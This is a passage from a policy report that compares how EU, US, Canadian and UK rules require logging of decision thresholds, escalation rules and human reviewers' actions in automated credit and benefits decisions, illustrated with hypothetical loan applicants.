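European standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. If a company follows a standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that it complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains the separate roles of two draft standards on logging. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international technical specification, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard that connects such specifications to the AI Act.

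Both standards, ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1, were still unfinished in Europe in late 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June, but in November *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, still listed the German version as a project. The draft of prEN 18229-1 went out for comment on 28 May 2026. CEN, the European standards organisation, plans to publish that standard on 30 May 2027 and its version of ISO/IEC 24970 two weeks later. If there are no further delays, companies would have about six months before the first duties apply.

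The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, in CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, covers several things that Article 12 does not mention. It lists a user's override as an example of an event type and human oversight as one of three groups of triggers for logging. It also defines a *transfer of control* as a change in who controls the system, such as when an automated car hands over to its driver. The draft leaves the choice of which events to log to a risk assessment, so a system does not have to log every type of event that the draft defines or mentions.

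The company does have to justify, in its technical documentation, the criteria it used to decide which events are relevant and which of those to log. The documentation must also describe any interaction with human controllers and what the system does if the log fails, for example because its memory is full. If a lender's system logs every software error but no overrides, an auditor could then examine the written justification for that choice.

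The draft standard prEN 18229-1, part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that does not happen. If a senior underwriter has two days to decide and does nothing, the missing decision is an event the system can log. A separate clause covers events that may indicate a substantial modification.

It explains traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be detailed enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This covers less than a decision record would, because an authority could confirm that version 4.2 of the lender's model ran exactly as sold without being able to say why Anna's application went to an underwriter.

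How much traceability a system needs depends on the harm it could cause. One question in the draft is whether the harm would be irreversible. If so, the logs must be kept until somebody can identify the harm and its cause. Six months of logs would be far too little for a system that plans radiotherapy, because damage from a wrong dose may appear years later.

### Should the law fix the list of events?

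*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, bad delegation or oversight that nobody exercises, and a log of system events can miss all of these. The paper proposes a minimum set of additional records, which the table applies to Anna with invented details.

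| Proposed record | What it could contain for Anna |
|---|---|
| Transfers of authority | The system passed the decision to underwriter 27 on 13 March at 10:05 |
| Declared and observed role of the system | Declared: makes proposals. Observed: underwriters accept 98% of them |
| Oversight checkpoints | The underwriter had to compare the payslips with the application, and marked this as done at 10:12 |
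| Grounding signals, or signs that person and system understand the case in the same way | The underwriter opened the explanation of the score |
| Repair episodes, in which someone corrects a misunderstanding | The underwriter corrected her income from €2,900 to €2,100 |
| Owner of the final decision | Underwriter 27 |

Comparing the declared and observed roles may be the most useful of these. If underwriters accept 98% of the system's recommendations, the lender has a reason to test whether they catch planted errors before it tells a regulator that the system only gives advice.

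The paper illustrates its proposal with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong information about bereavement fares. The examples can show where the extra records would fit, but not how often those records would reveal a failure that an ordinary log misses.

The legal argument is weaker than the practical one. Article 12 covers events that a system can record automatically, and software can record that the underwriter opened an explanation but not that he understood it. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* does not claim that Article 12 requires this kind of record, and considers the duty of oversight in Article 14 a better basis. That reading seems closer to the wording of the Act.

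There is also a good case for leaving the choice of events to a risk assessment. An insulin pump should log the patient's blood glucose before and after each dose, which would make no sense for a hiring system. A single list covering both would be very long or very vague. The ISO/IEC draft adds that developers often learn what they need to log only once a system is running, and that logging costs money and can slow the system down.

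A second Spanish guide, by AESIA (2025), turns this approach into a procedure. For each measure it takes against a risk, a company decides whether it needs evidence of some event and, if so, designs a record of that event. The company repeats this step when the system or its context changes. The guide also lists information that records often contain, including the model version and the "configuration parameters", which would normally include a threshold stored in the system's settings.

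However, a risk assessment covers only the risks that somebody thought of. The provider usually assesses the system before selling it, while the lender may choose the threshold afterwards. Each could reasonably assume that the other is recording the threshold. The "unwitting opacity" that Cobbe and colleagues describe can therefore arise even in a company that follows the procedure carefully.

A standard could combine the two approaches by requiring some records everywhere and leaving most other events to the risk assessment. The score, the threshold, the system's proposal and the person's decision would be sensible to require, because they take up very little space and matter in almost any system that sorts people by score. Grounding signals are poorly suited to a general rule, because they are hard to interpret and require close monitoring of employees.

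### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Until the AI Act's duties apply, the GDPR is the main EU law on automated decisions about individuals. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person does not object. A company may make such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

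The lender's software refused Ben on its own, so the lender would need one of these exceptions. Anna's case is different because an underwriter refused her loan after examining her payslips.

The company that calculates a score is often not the one that refuses the applicant. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, sells banks scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. It told her the score and outlined how it calculated such scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

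On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice rejected this argument (case C-634/21). It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases.

The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could not demand the relevant information from SCHUFA, and the bank could not supply it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Under the judgment, she can request that information from SCHUFA, including the kind of explanation the Court described in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in 2025.

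The 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not change Article 22. In November 2025, the Commission separately proposed rewriting it as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. A company could then justify an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would help Ben's lender, but it would probably not affect whether a score is itself a decision. Parliament and the member states may since have adopted the proposal, so the current wording is worth checking before relying on it.

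The SCHUFA judgment makes it important to record how much a bank relies on a score. Suppose two banks buy scores from the same agency, and each has a cut-off below which it normally refuses credit.

| | Refused just below the cut-off | Refused just above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 97% | 10% |
| Bank B | 34% | 30% |

Applicants just above and just below a cut-off are usually much alike, so a large difference in their refusal rates comes mainly from the score. Bank A draws strongly on the score, so the agency's score probably counts as the decision in law. Bank B seems to decide mostly on other grounds. The overall refusal rate for people with poor scores would be weaker evidence of the score's influence, because many of them may also have low incomes or large debts.

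This comparison requires the score, the cut-off in force and the outcome for every applicant, including those the bank accepted. It could miss a bank that has no fixed cut-off but still relies heavily on the score, so the reasons for individual refusals matter too.

The agency cannot make the comparison alone, because it has the scores and the banks have the cut-offs and outcomes. The agency would be wise to require its customers by contract to report how they use the scores. Otherwise it may unknowingly be making decisions that Article 22 prohibits.

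A company that makes automated decisions should record which exception it relies on, whether the person asked for human intervention, and what the reviewer considered. Ben's lender could show that he objected and that an employee looked at his case two days later. But the employee's only reason, "score too high", repeats the automated result.

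## What banking, privacy and public-sector rules outside the EU require

The EU's AI Act requires documentation and logs but doesn't mention decision thresholds, and neither do most rules elsewhere. The clearest exception is a New York banking regulation that is almost ten years old. The rules can be compared by whether they require an organisation to record the threshold, the escalation rule and the reviewer's action, and by who may inspect those records.

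### New York's Part 504

Part 504 applies to banks and other financial firms that New York State supervises. It covers software that checks past transactions for signs of money laundering, and software that stops payments to people under US sanctions. It took effect on 1 January 2017, according to the accounting firm EisnerAmper.

Under the text published by Justia, a legal database, a bank's documentation must set out its "current detection scenarios and the underlying assumptions, parameters, and thresholds". A *detection scenario* is a pattern that raises an alert. A hypothetical scenario might raise an alert when a customer makes at least three cash deposits of $8,000 to $10,000 within ten days. Its underlying assumption would be that some people split up their money to avoid the report that banks must file on cash transactions above $10,000. With this entry, an examiner can check whether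 three deposits of $8,500 should have raised an alert and ask why the lower limit is not $7,000.

The rule also requires a bank to have written protocols for how staff investigate alerts, how they decide which ones to report, who is responsible for that decision, and how they document the process. It does not set a time limit for each alert or a default outcome if nobody investigates it.

A bank must also have procedures to control, report and audit changes to its monitoring. These would normally produce some history of past settings, but the rule requires the bank to document only its current thresholds. A bank that overwrites its settings document with each change might therefore comply and still be unable to show an examiner which threshold applied two years ago.

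Part 504 requires banks to fund the monitoring properly too. "Not enough investigators" would therefore be a poor rationale for an alert limit like the ones at U.S. Bank. (U.S. Bank has a national charter, so the rule doesn't apply to it.)

The final rule is less strict than the state's proposal. The law firm WilmerHale (2016) notes that the final rule requires the features of a monitoring programme only "to the extent they are applicable", a concession to the industry. The proposal would also have required documentation to be "easily understandable", but the final text omits those words.

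The head of the state's Department of Financial Services can inspect the records, and the board or a senior officer must certify each year that the firm complies. In August 2022, the Department fined Robinhood's cryptocurrency business $30 million, partly because it had certified compliance in 2019 when its monitoring was inadequate. The Department criticized the firm for, among other things, setting an arbitrarily high dollar threshold for reports on unusual transactions. Customers have no access to any of this, and federal law prohibits banks from telling them about suspicious activity reports.

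### Cut-offs and overrides in federal bank supervision

Federal guidance on credit scoring used to be more specific than it is now. In its 1997 bulletin *Credit Scoring Models*, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, asked banks to track all overrides by reason. It distinguished overrides that follow a bank policy from those based on information the model lacks and those based on a "gut feeling". The underwriter who refused Anna relied on information the model lacked, because only he had compared her payslips with her application.

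The OCC also wanted clear guidelines on who may override a score and when, partly to prevent discrimination. Its examiners might compare white applicants approved by override with refused Black applicants who had similar scores. They could do this only if the bank had kept the scores and a record of the overrides.

The OCC also recommended keeping a "portfolio chronology log" of events relevant to lending, because a change of strategy can look like a fault in the model. For example, if defaults rise after a bank lowers its cut-off, the model may be working as well as before. The OCC noted that many banks did not keep one.

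The bulletin was unusually precise about how to count overrides. A *low-side override* approves an applicant whose score is below the cut-off, and a *high-side override* refuses one whose score is above it. Some banks reviewed applicants whose scores fell within a band, such as 190 to 210, and didn't count any of those decisions as overrides. The OCC considered this inappropriate and recommended using 210 as the cut-off in that example.

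Suppose 250 applicants score below 190 and another 150 fall in the band between 190 and 210. Reviewers approve 5 of the 250 and 100 of the 150. A bank that ignores the band reports a low-side override rate of 5/250, or 2%. With the cut-off at 210, the rate is 105/400, or 26%. The 2% rate excludes 100 of the 105 loans that depended on a reviewer's judgement.

Anna's lender calls its refusal an override because the system had proposed to approve her. Under the OCC's method it was not an override, because her score did not meet the approval threshold and only an approval would have counted as one. An entry that contains only the word "override" is ambiguous, and an examiner needs the score, the threshold, the system's proposal and the decision to count it correctly.

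On 17 April 2026, the OCC withdrew the bulletin when it issued new guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new guidance also replaces the agencies' 2011 guidance on models, which bankers know by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) describes good practice in testing, monitoring and documenting models. It says banks should assess and document key modelling choices and assumptions, but it does not mention cut-off scores or overrides. Its definition of a model excludes "deterministic rule-based processes" that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. As under the AI Act, a company could argue that code which only compares a score with a threshold falls outside the definition. An examiner might answer that the guidance also covers how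 a bank uses a model, which includes the threshold.

The guidance is not binding. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they may still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, but the OCC says the agencies plan to ask the public for information about banks' use of them.

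Flexible guidance is defensible because a bank with one simple scorecard may not need the same procedures as a bank with hundreds of models. But the guidance defines *model risk* in terms of adverse financial consequences, so it gives a bank little reason to document a threshold that wrongly refuses people if those errors cost the bank little.

The FDIC's March 2007 manual for credit card banks is closer to the OCC's old approach. Examiners should review the number and types of overrides, check that managers read the override reports, and find out whether overrides have affected loan quality. The manual warns that a high volume of overrides "is equivalent to having no cut-off score".

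### What US lenders must tell a refused applicant

Bank examinations are confidential, so applicants refused credit in the United States depend mainly on Regulation B to learn why. The regulation implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and has applied since 1975. A lender must generally tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them.

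Regulation B does not allow a lender to explain a refusal only by citing its internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score. Under this rule, the employee who upheld Ben's refusal could not have given "score too high" as the reason. The lender would have had to name the factors that produced the score, such as large debts relative to his income.

Ben can learn from this what he might change, but not how close he came to approval. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender that relied on a credit bureau's score to disclose that score and the range of possible scores, but not the cut-off. An applicant can therefore learn that he scored 640 on a scale from 300 to 850 without finding out that 645 would have been enough.

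The official commentary on Regulation B covers the review band, which it calls a "gray band". If the score neither approves nor refuses an applicant, and a person then refuses the loan, the reasons given to the applicant must come from both the score and the person's assessment. Anna's notice might mention her short credit history, which kept her from automatic approval, and the mismatch between her payslips and her application. To write the notice, the lender needs a record of her referral to review and the underwriter's findings. It does not have to tell her the escalation rule.

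Under US Regulation B, a consumer lender must keep the application, the information it used to evaluate the applicant and the notice of its decision for 25 months after notifying the applicant. That information includes the applicant's score. The threshold is less clearly covered, because the lender applies it to every applicant, but a cautious lender would keep it anyway. Federal agencies enforce the regulation, and applicants can also sue for damages.

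### California's test of human involvement

New state rules on automated decisions start in California and Colorado on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The two states' rules treat human review very differently.

California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in areas such as jobs, housing, education, lending and health care. The rules apply unless a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

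A business that fails this test must notify people before it uses the technology. It must usually let them opt out or appeal to a person, and must explain on request how the system reached its output about them. It must also write a risk assessment that describes the system's logic, its assumptions, and how the business will use the output. The regulations don't mention decision thresholds in these duties, but a business would find it hard to describe how it uses a score without saying which scores lead to which outcomes.

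The California Privacy Protection Agency and the state's attorney general can demand the risk assessment and enforce the rules. A business most needs good records of human review when it claims its reviewers are involved enough that the automated-decision rules do not apply, because it may have little other evidence to show these regulators.

Anna's underwriter would probably pass the test, because he compared her payslips with her application and had the authority to refuse her. The rules might not help her anyway, because California's privacy law exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law already covers, which includes much of what lenders hold. The rules are likely to matter more to job applicants.

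### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. The governor signed its replacement on 14 May 2026. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI could still delay the new law's start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when a system's output "materially influences" an important decision, for example by scoring or ranking people. Unlike in California, having a person make the final decision does not by itself exempt a company from the law.

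Companies that develop or use such systems must keep records for three years. A developer's records must include version identifiers, *changelogs* (lists of what changed between versions) and important updates, including changes to default settings. The law states only that the records of a company using the system "may include" such items, as applicable. A software company that lowered its product's default threshold from 0.50 to 0.40 would therefore have to record this if the change was likely to have a material effect. When Anna's lender raised its own threshold from 0.10 to 0.12, the law would have required a record only if the lender needed one to prove that it had complied.

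People who receive an adverse decision can ask for *meaningful human review*, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and not "default to the system output". The last condition addresses automation bias unusually directly. A company could use planted-error tests or provisional decisions to support a claim that it meets this condition, though the law requires neither.

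The company must also explain the system's role within 30 days of an adverse decision. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require the company to describe the role of any human reviewers and, if a score was a principal reason for the decision, to disclose the score. In one of the draft's examples, a landlord charges a tenant a larger deposit because she scored 82 out of 100 for risk of property damage. The sample explanation includes her score but not the threshold for the larger deposit. Without that threshold, a tenant who finds a mistake in her rental history can't tell whether a corrected score of, for example, 78 would have lowered her deposit.

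According to the law firm Seyfarth, the draft rules would also require human review to be staffed and documented. The state revised the draft in October and must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027.

Financial firms have tried to limit what counts as material influence. AFSA (2026), a trade association of consumer lenders, argued that a consistently applied policy, such as a minimum credit score, often governs a credit decision, and that this policy is independent of the model's output. The argument works for a policy of refusing anyone in bankruptcy, because it needs no score. It is much weaker for Ben, because the lender refused him by comparing the model's score with a threshold of 0.167, which it could not have applied without the score.

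SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, asked the state to recognise that automatically sorting cases for human review does not materially influence a decision. That would exempt many escalation rules from the law. SIFMA has a good point where people decide every case and the software only sets the order in which they see them. But at Anna's lender, applicants who score below 0.10 get their loans without anyone examining their payslips, so the sorting determined whether a person would look for a reason to refuse her.

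Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 a company will usually get 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. The attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that this promise is not binding and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

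The privacy group EPIC, by contrast, complains that Colorado's law exempts many likely users of these systems and does not let individuals sue. For example, the law does not cover software for fraud prevention and money-laundering checks. A lender that sends a notice under Regulation B does not need to send another if that notice also meets Colorado's requirements.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments, not companies. It took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020.

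A department must complete a questionnaire called the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, which gives the system a percentage score. Scores of up to 25% put it in Level I, up to 50% in Level II, up to 75% in Level III and anything higher in Level IV. Software may decide without a person at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

The questionnaire asks whether the system's audit trail identifies the version behind each decision, whether people can override the system, and whether the department will log the overrides. It does not make every one of these records compulsory. "Yes" answers earn points for reducing risk, and a department that earns at least 80% of those points has its impact score reduced by 15%.

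Suppose a benefits system scores 58%, which puts it in Level III. The 15% reduction lowers its score to 58% × 0.85 = 49.3%, which moves it to Level II. A promise to log overrides can therefore help remove the requirement that a person make the final decision. Giving credit for safeguards makes sense in general, but a log of overrides is of little use if no person reviews the decisions.

Departments must publish the results, so anyone can read their answers. The questionnaire has no question about the score at which the system itself changes an outcome. The directive does not provide for fines. The Treasury Board, which issued it, oversees compliance. A person who loses a benefit has to use the ordinary routes of appeal or go to court.

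### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

On 5 February 2026, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the restriction on solely automated decisions. The new rules apply to a decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects and there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on *profiling*, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

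Organisations now have more freedom to make these decisions, except where they use sensitive data such as health records. But they have to tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

The Act does not specify what records would prove that a person was meaningfully involved. In draft guidance, the data protection regulator partly fills this gap by telling organisations to record how the reviewer took part. The regulator can demand documents and impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

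The UK's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* requires government departments to publish a description of each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public. It became mandatory for central departments in 2024, and the government later extended it to some other public bodies. The template has fields for how a tool fits into the decision, what human reviewers check, what training they receive and how someone can appeal.

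A benefit claimant can learn from a published description of this kind that a caseworker is supposed to check the tool's output, but not whether anyone checked it in her own case. The template has no separate field for a decision threshold, although a department may state one. The duty to publish comes from government policy, not statute, so a department that publishes nothing faces no fine. The duty does not cover police forces, so their refusal to disclose the threshold for the national face database would not breach it.

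### The rules compared

In the table, "named" means the rule or its official guidance mentions the item, and "implied" means an organisation would find it hard to comply without recording the item.

| Rule | Applies from | Threshold | Escalation rule | Reviewer's action | Who can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Part 504 | January 2017 | Named | Named, as protocols for alerts | Named | State regulator |
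| OCC credit-scoring bulletin | 1997, withdrawn April 2026 | Named | Named, as cut-off bands | Named, as overrides by reason | Bank examiners |
| Joint US model guidance | April 2026, not binding | Implied at most | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Bank examiners |
| Regulation B | 1975 | Implied | Named, as the gray band | Named, as reasons for refusal | Federal agencies; applicants see the reasons |
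| California | January 2027 | Implied | Implied | Implied | Privacy agency and attorney general; people can request an explanation |
| Colorado | January 2027 | Implied | Named, as review on request | Implied | Attorney general; people receive a notice |
| Canada's directive | April 2020 | Implied | Named, through impact levels | Named in the questionnaire | Treasury Board; the public sees the assessment |
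| UK 2025 Act | February 2026 | Implied | Named, as human intervention | Named in draft guidance | Data protection regulator; people receive information |
| UK transparency standard | 2024, by policy | Optional | Named in general terms | Named in general terms | Anyone |

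## Who can see the records, and how keeping them changes behaviour

Under most of the rules outside the EU, officials can inspect a threshold, but the people it affected get at most an explanation. EU law divides access in much the same way. Many organisations would prefer to keep their thresholds private, and their staff may work differently once they know somebody could read the records.

### Inspectors, courts and auditors

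The AI Act relies on *market-surveillance authorities*, national bodies that check whether products follow the rules. Under *Article 74* of the Act, a bank's financial supervisor usually has this role for the AI in its financial services, and a data protection authority usually has it for police systems. Providers must give the authority full access to their documentation and their training and testing data. The authority can demand source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and its other checks have proved insufficient.

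Source code would probably not explain Ben's refusal, because a threshold of 0.167 is normally a setting and not part of the program. The lender may also have chosen it without telling the provider. In that case the authority would have to demand the information from the lender, using its general powers, which the Act extends to deployers.

The EU's AI Office directly supervises some systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms. The 2026 amendments, as published by the Council of the European Union (2026), allow the Office's inspectors to enter business premises and copy records. The Office can also appoint outside auditors and order a company to keep documents, which is useful when the company would otherwise be allowed to delete its logs after six months.

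Member states had until August 2025 to designate the authorities that would use these powers, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) found a year later that only a few had notified the Commission of a contact point. It lists Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania, plus three countries whose decisions were not yet final.

Under the amended Act, an equality body that wants to know whether a lender's threshold refuses more women than men has to ask the market-surveillance authority for the documents. The authority must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. The Act requires this "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. Ireland's human rights commission had asked for changes that would let such bodies obtain and use the documents promptly (IHREC's *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment*).

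In a lawsuit, each side can usually obtain some of the other's records through the court, as Cigna's patients did. EU courts can look at confidential material before deciding how much of it the other side may see. In cases about stolen trade secrets, for example, a court can let only a small group see a document, as long as the group includes at least one person from each side and each side's lawyers.

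Independent auditors generally have no right of access of their own, so the organisation must invite them or an authority must appoint them. A credit agency could in theory audit the lenders that buy its scores to find out what thresholds they use. The law firm Pinsent Masons thinks this is highly unlikely to be commercially viable or acceptable to the lenders.

### What a refused applicant can ask for

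Article 15 of the GDPR lets people obtain the personal data an organisation holds about them, which would include Ben's score. For decisions made solely by software, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Anna has a weaker claim to that information because an underwriter refused her, and in the Uber case the Amsterdam court limited the right to fully automated decisions.

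The European Commission's *Article 86* could help her. It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, even if the software did not decide alone. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

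An underwriter saw Anna's file only because of her score of 0.11. That weakens an objection her lender might make, that the refusal wasn't based on the system's output because the underwriter went against its proposal. In a fair explanation, the lender would tell her that her score was slightly too high for automatic approval and that her payslips showed less income than her application. Article 86 doesn't clearly require the lender to add that the limit was 0.10.

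The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the GDPR may limit the article's practical effect. That seems right for Ben, who can already use Article 15, but less so for people in Anna's position.

For now, Article 86 probably helps neither of them. It formally applies from August 2026, because the amendments postponed only the rules on high-risk systems in another chapter. But the exemption for older systems seems to cover Article 86 too, so a private lender that keeps its existing scoring system unchanged may never have to give an explanation under it.

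### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, is the leading judgment on how much an organisation has to explain. A mobile phone operator refused to give a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet had judged her not creditworthy enough in an automated credit assessment.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, and it argued that trade secrecy protected it from disclosing more. In 2019, an Austrian court found this disclosure insufficient, but the company added nothing, and Vienna's city council refused to enforce the ruling.

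CK went back to court, where the judge appointed an expert to work out what the company had to provide. The expert's list included CK's data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the company's answer.

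CK had good reason to want a check, because the information she had received suggested that her credit standing was very good, which did not fit with a refusal over €10 a month.

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company can't satisfy the duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different personal data would have changed the result. If Dun & Bradstreet had given CK one result and the operator another, it also had to explain the difference.

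The Court ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case. Austrian law generally denied access that would compromise a trade secret, and the Court found that this blanket rule conflicts with the GDPR.

### Does the judgment reach the threshold?

CK probably faced two automated decisions. Dun & Bradstreet calculated a score, and the operator then refused her, arguably because it had set a minimum score in advance and hers was below it. The SAFE Finance Blog, which draws this distinction, notes that the second decision was not part of the case. The Court therefore did not rule on whether CK could learn the minimum score.

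The judgment's reasoning seems to extend that far if the operator's refusal was automated. The operator would then have to explain the principles it applied to reach its result, and a minimum score may have been the only one. It would also need to know the minimum to say how different data would have changed the result. Suppose Ben's lender tells him that it would have approved him if his monthly debt payments had been €150 lower. To work that out, the lender has to find the debt level at which his score falls to the threshold of 0.167, but it can give him the €150 figure without revealing the threshold. The judgment may therefore let people learn how a threshold affected them but not what the threshold was.

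The Court also treated the score itself as the decision, as it had in the SCHUFA case. Pinsent Masons considers it an open question whether that will be the default. If it is, an operator may send customers like CK to the credit agency for an explanation, and the agency may not know the operator's minimum score.

CK's case shows why she might need both the score the operator received and the minimum it applied. She was refused despite a "very good" score. The operator could have received a different score from the one she saw, as the Austrian court suspected, or it could have received the same score and applied an extremely high minimum. An entry containing both figures would show which had happened.

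### How strong is the case for secrecy?

The usual argument for keeping a threshold secret is that people would game it by changing what the system measures without changing what it is meant to detect. This is convincing for money laundering. If a bank announced that three cash deposits of $8,000 to $10,000 in ten days raise an alert, a criminal could deposit $7,900 each time.

The argument is less convincing for loans. Ben could know that the limit was 0.167 and still not know how the model turns his debts into a score. If he lowered his score by paying off debts, he would really be a safer borrower. An applicant can invent an income without knowing the threshold, although knowing it might help him decide how much to invent. Anna's lender has more reason to keep its lower threshold secret, because nobody checks the payslips of applicants who score below 0.10. It could also deter such lies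 by checking the payslips of a random sample of these applicants.

Thresholds can also have commercial value. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, it is valuable for that reason, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. If two lenders buy scores from the same agency, a lender that learns the other's minimum score knows exactly which customers the other turns away. If each uses its own model, a competitor learns little from a threshold of 0.167, because the models' scales are not comparable.

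Security is a stronger concern in card fraud, where criminals can try many payments and adjust the amounts. But they can find the limit this way even if it is kept secret, so secrecy slows the attack more than it prevents it.

Several compromises give outsiders part of the information.

| Compromise | What it allows | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Only a regulator or court sees the threshold | Somebody independent can check it against the decision | The applicant depends on an official having the time and interest to ask |
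| The organisation publishes the threshold after a delay | Researchers and journalists can study past decisions | The deadline for an appeal may have passed |
| The applicant learns how far the score was from the threshold | They can see whether a small mistake in their data mattered | Anyone who also knows the score can work out the threshold |
| The applicant learns what change would have reversed the decision | They know what to correct or improve | They cannot check the answer themselves |

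The first is the Court's solution for disputed trade secrets. It works well for a single complaint that reaches an authority, but less well for problems nobody has complained about. For example, the UK's data protection regulator learned of the bias in the police's face-matching software a year late, despite being in regular contact with them.

A lender could delay disclosure by publishing a keyed hash of its threshold on the day the threshold takes effect, then publishing the threshold and the key a year later. Readers could then check that the lender had not changed the number since publishing the hash. The delay should run from the day the threshold takes effect. If it ran from the day the lender replaced the threshold, a lender that never replaced its threshold would never have to publish it.

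Telling applicants exactly how far they were from the threshold does very little to hide it. Ben has a right to his score of 0.20, so if he learns that he missed approval by 0.033, he can work out that the limit was 0.167. The lender could instead tell him only that he was within 0.05 of approval, but a consumer group could still collect the scores of a few hundred customers and look for the point where approvals stop. A lender that gives people their scores and uses one threshold for everyone probably can't keep it secret for long, which is a reason not to sacrifice much to try.

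An explanation of what would have reversed a decision can also go out of date. Ben's lender refused him on 11 March and raised its threshold to 0.286 the next day. Suppose it told him in April only that lower debts would have got him the loan. That would be true of the March decision, but he might spend months paying off debts when he could already apply again. The lender should tell him that the threshold has changed, even if it doesn't give the new number.

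### Accountability capture

Access to records is useful only if the records describe what people really do, and keeping records can change how people work. In the 1990s, the computing scholar Philip Agre used the word *capture* for the way organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. They break an activity into units that a computer can record, and people then start to organise their work around those units.

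Chappidi and colleagues apply the idea to records that organisations keep so that others can hold them to account. They use the term *accountability capture* for the way this record-keeping reshapes the organisation and the system it is supposed to describe. In one of their examples, employers use entry badges to check that staff come to the office as required. Some employees responded by "coffee badging", which means badging in briefly and leaving. Amazon then began to require visits of at least two hours, so it also had to track when people left.

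The same could easily happen to reviewers. Suppose a lender starts questioning every review shorter than two minutes. Some underwriters will read more carefully, and others will leave the file open while they do something else. The log will show longer reviews either way, so review time becomes worse evidence of careful reading than it was before the rule.

Chappidi and colleagues surveyed practitioners to find out how common such effects are. They recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in online research. They screened 400 professionals with software development experience and invited those who said they worked with or managed algorithmic systems, until they had 100 full responses. The respondents came from 21 countries and many sectors, and most had five years' experience or less.

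| Finding | Share of the 100 respondents |
|---|---|
| Their organisation records information about the system automatically | 87% |
| It still keeps some records by hand | 47% |
| It fails to record information that it should or would prefer to record | 15% |
| It has to record information that it would prefer not to | 16% |
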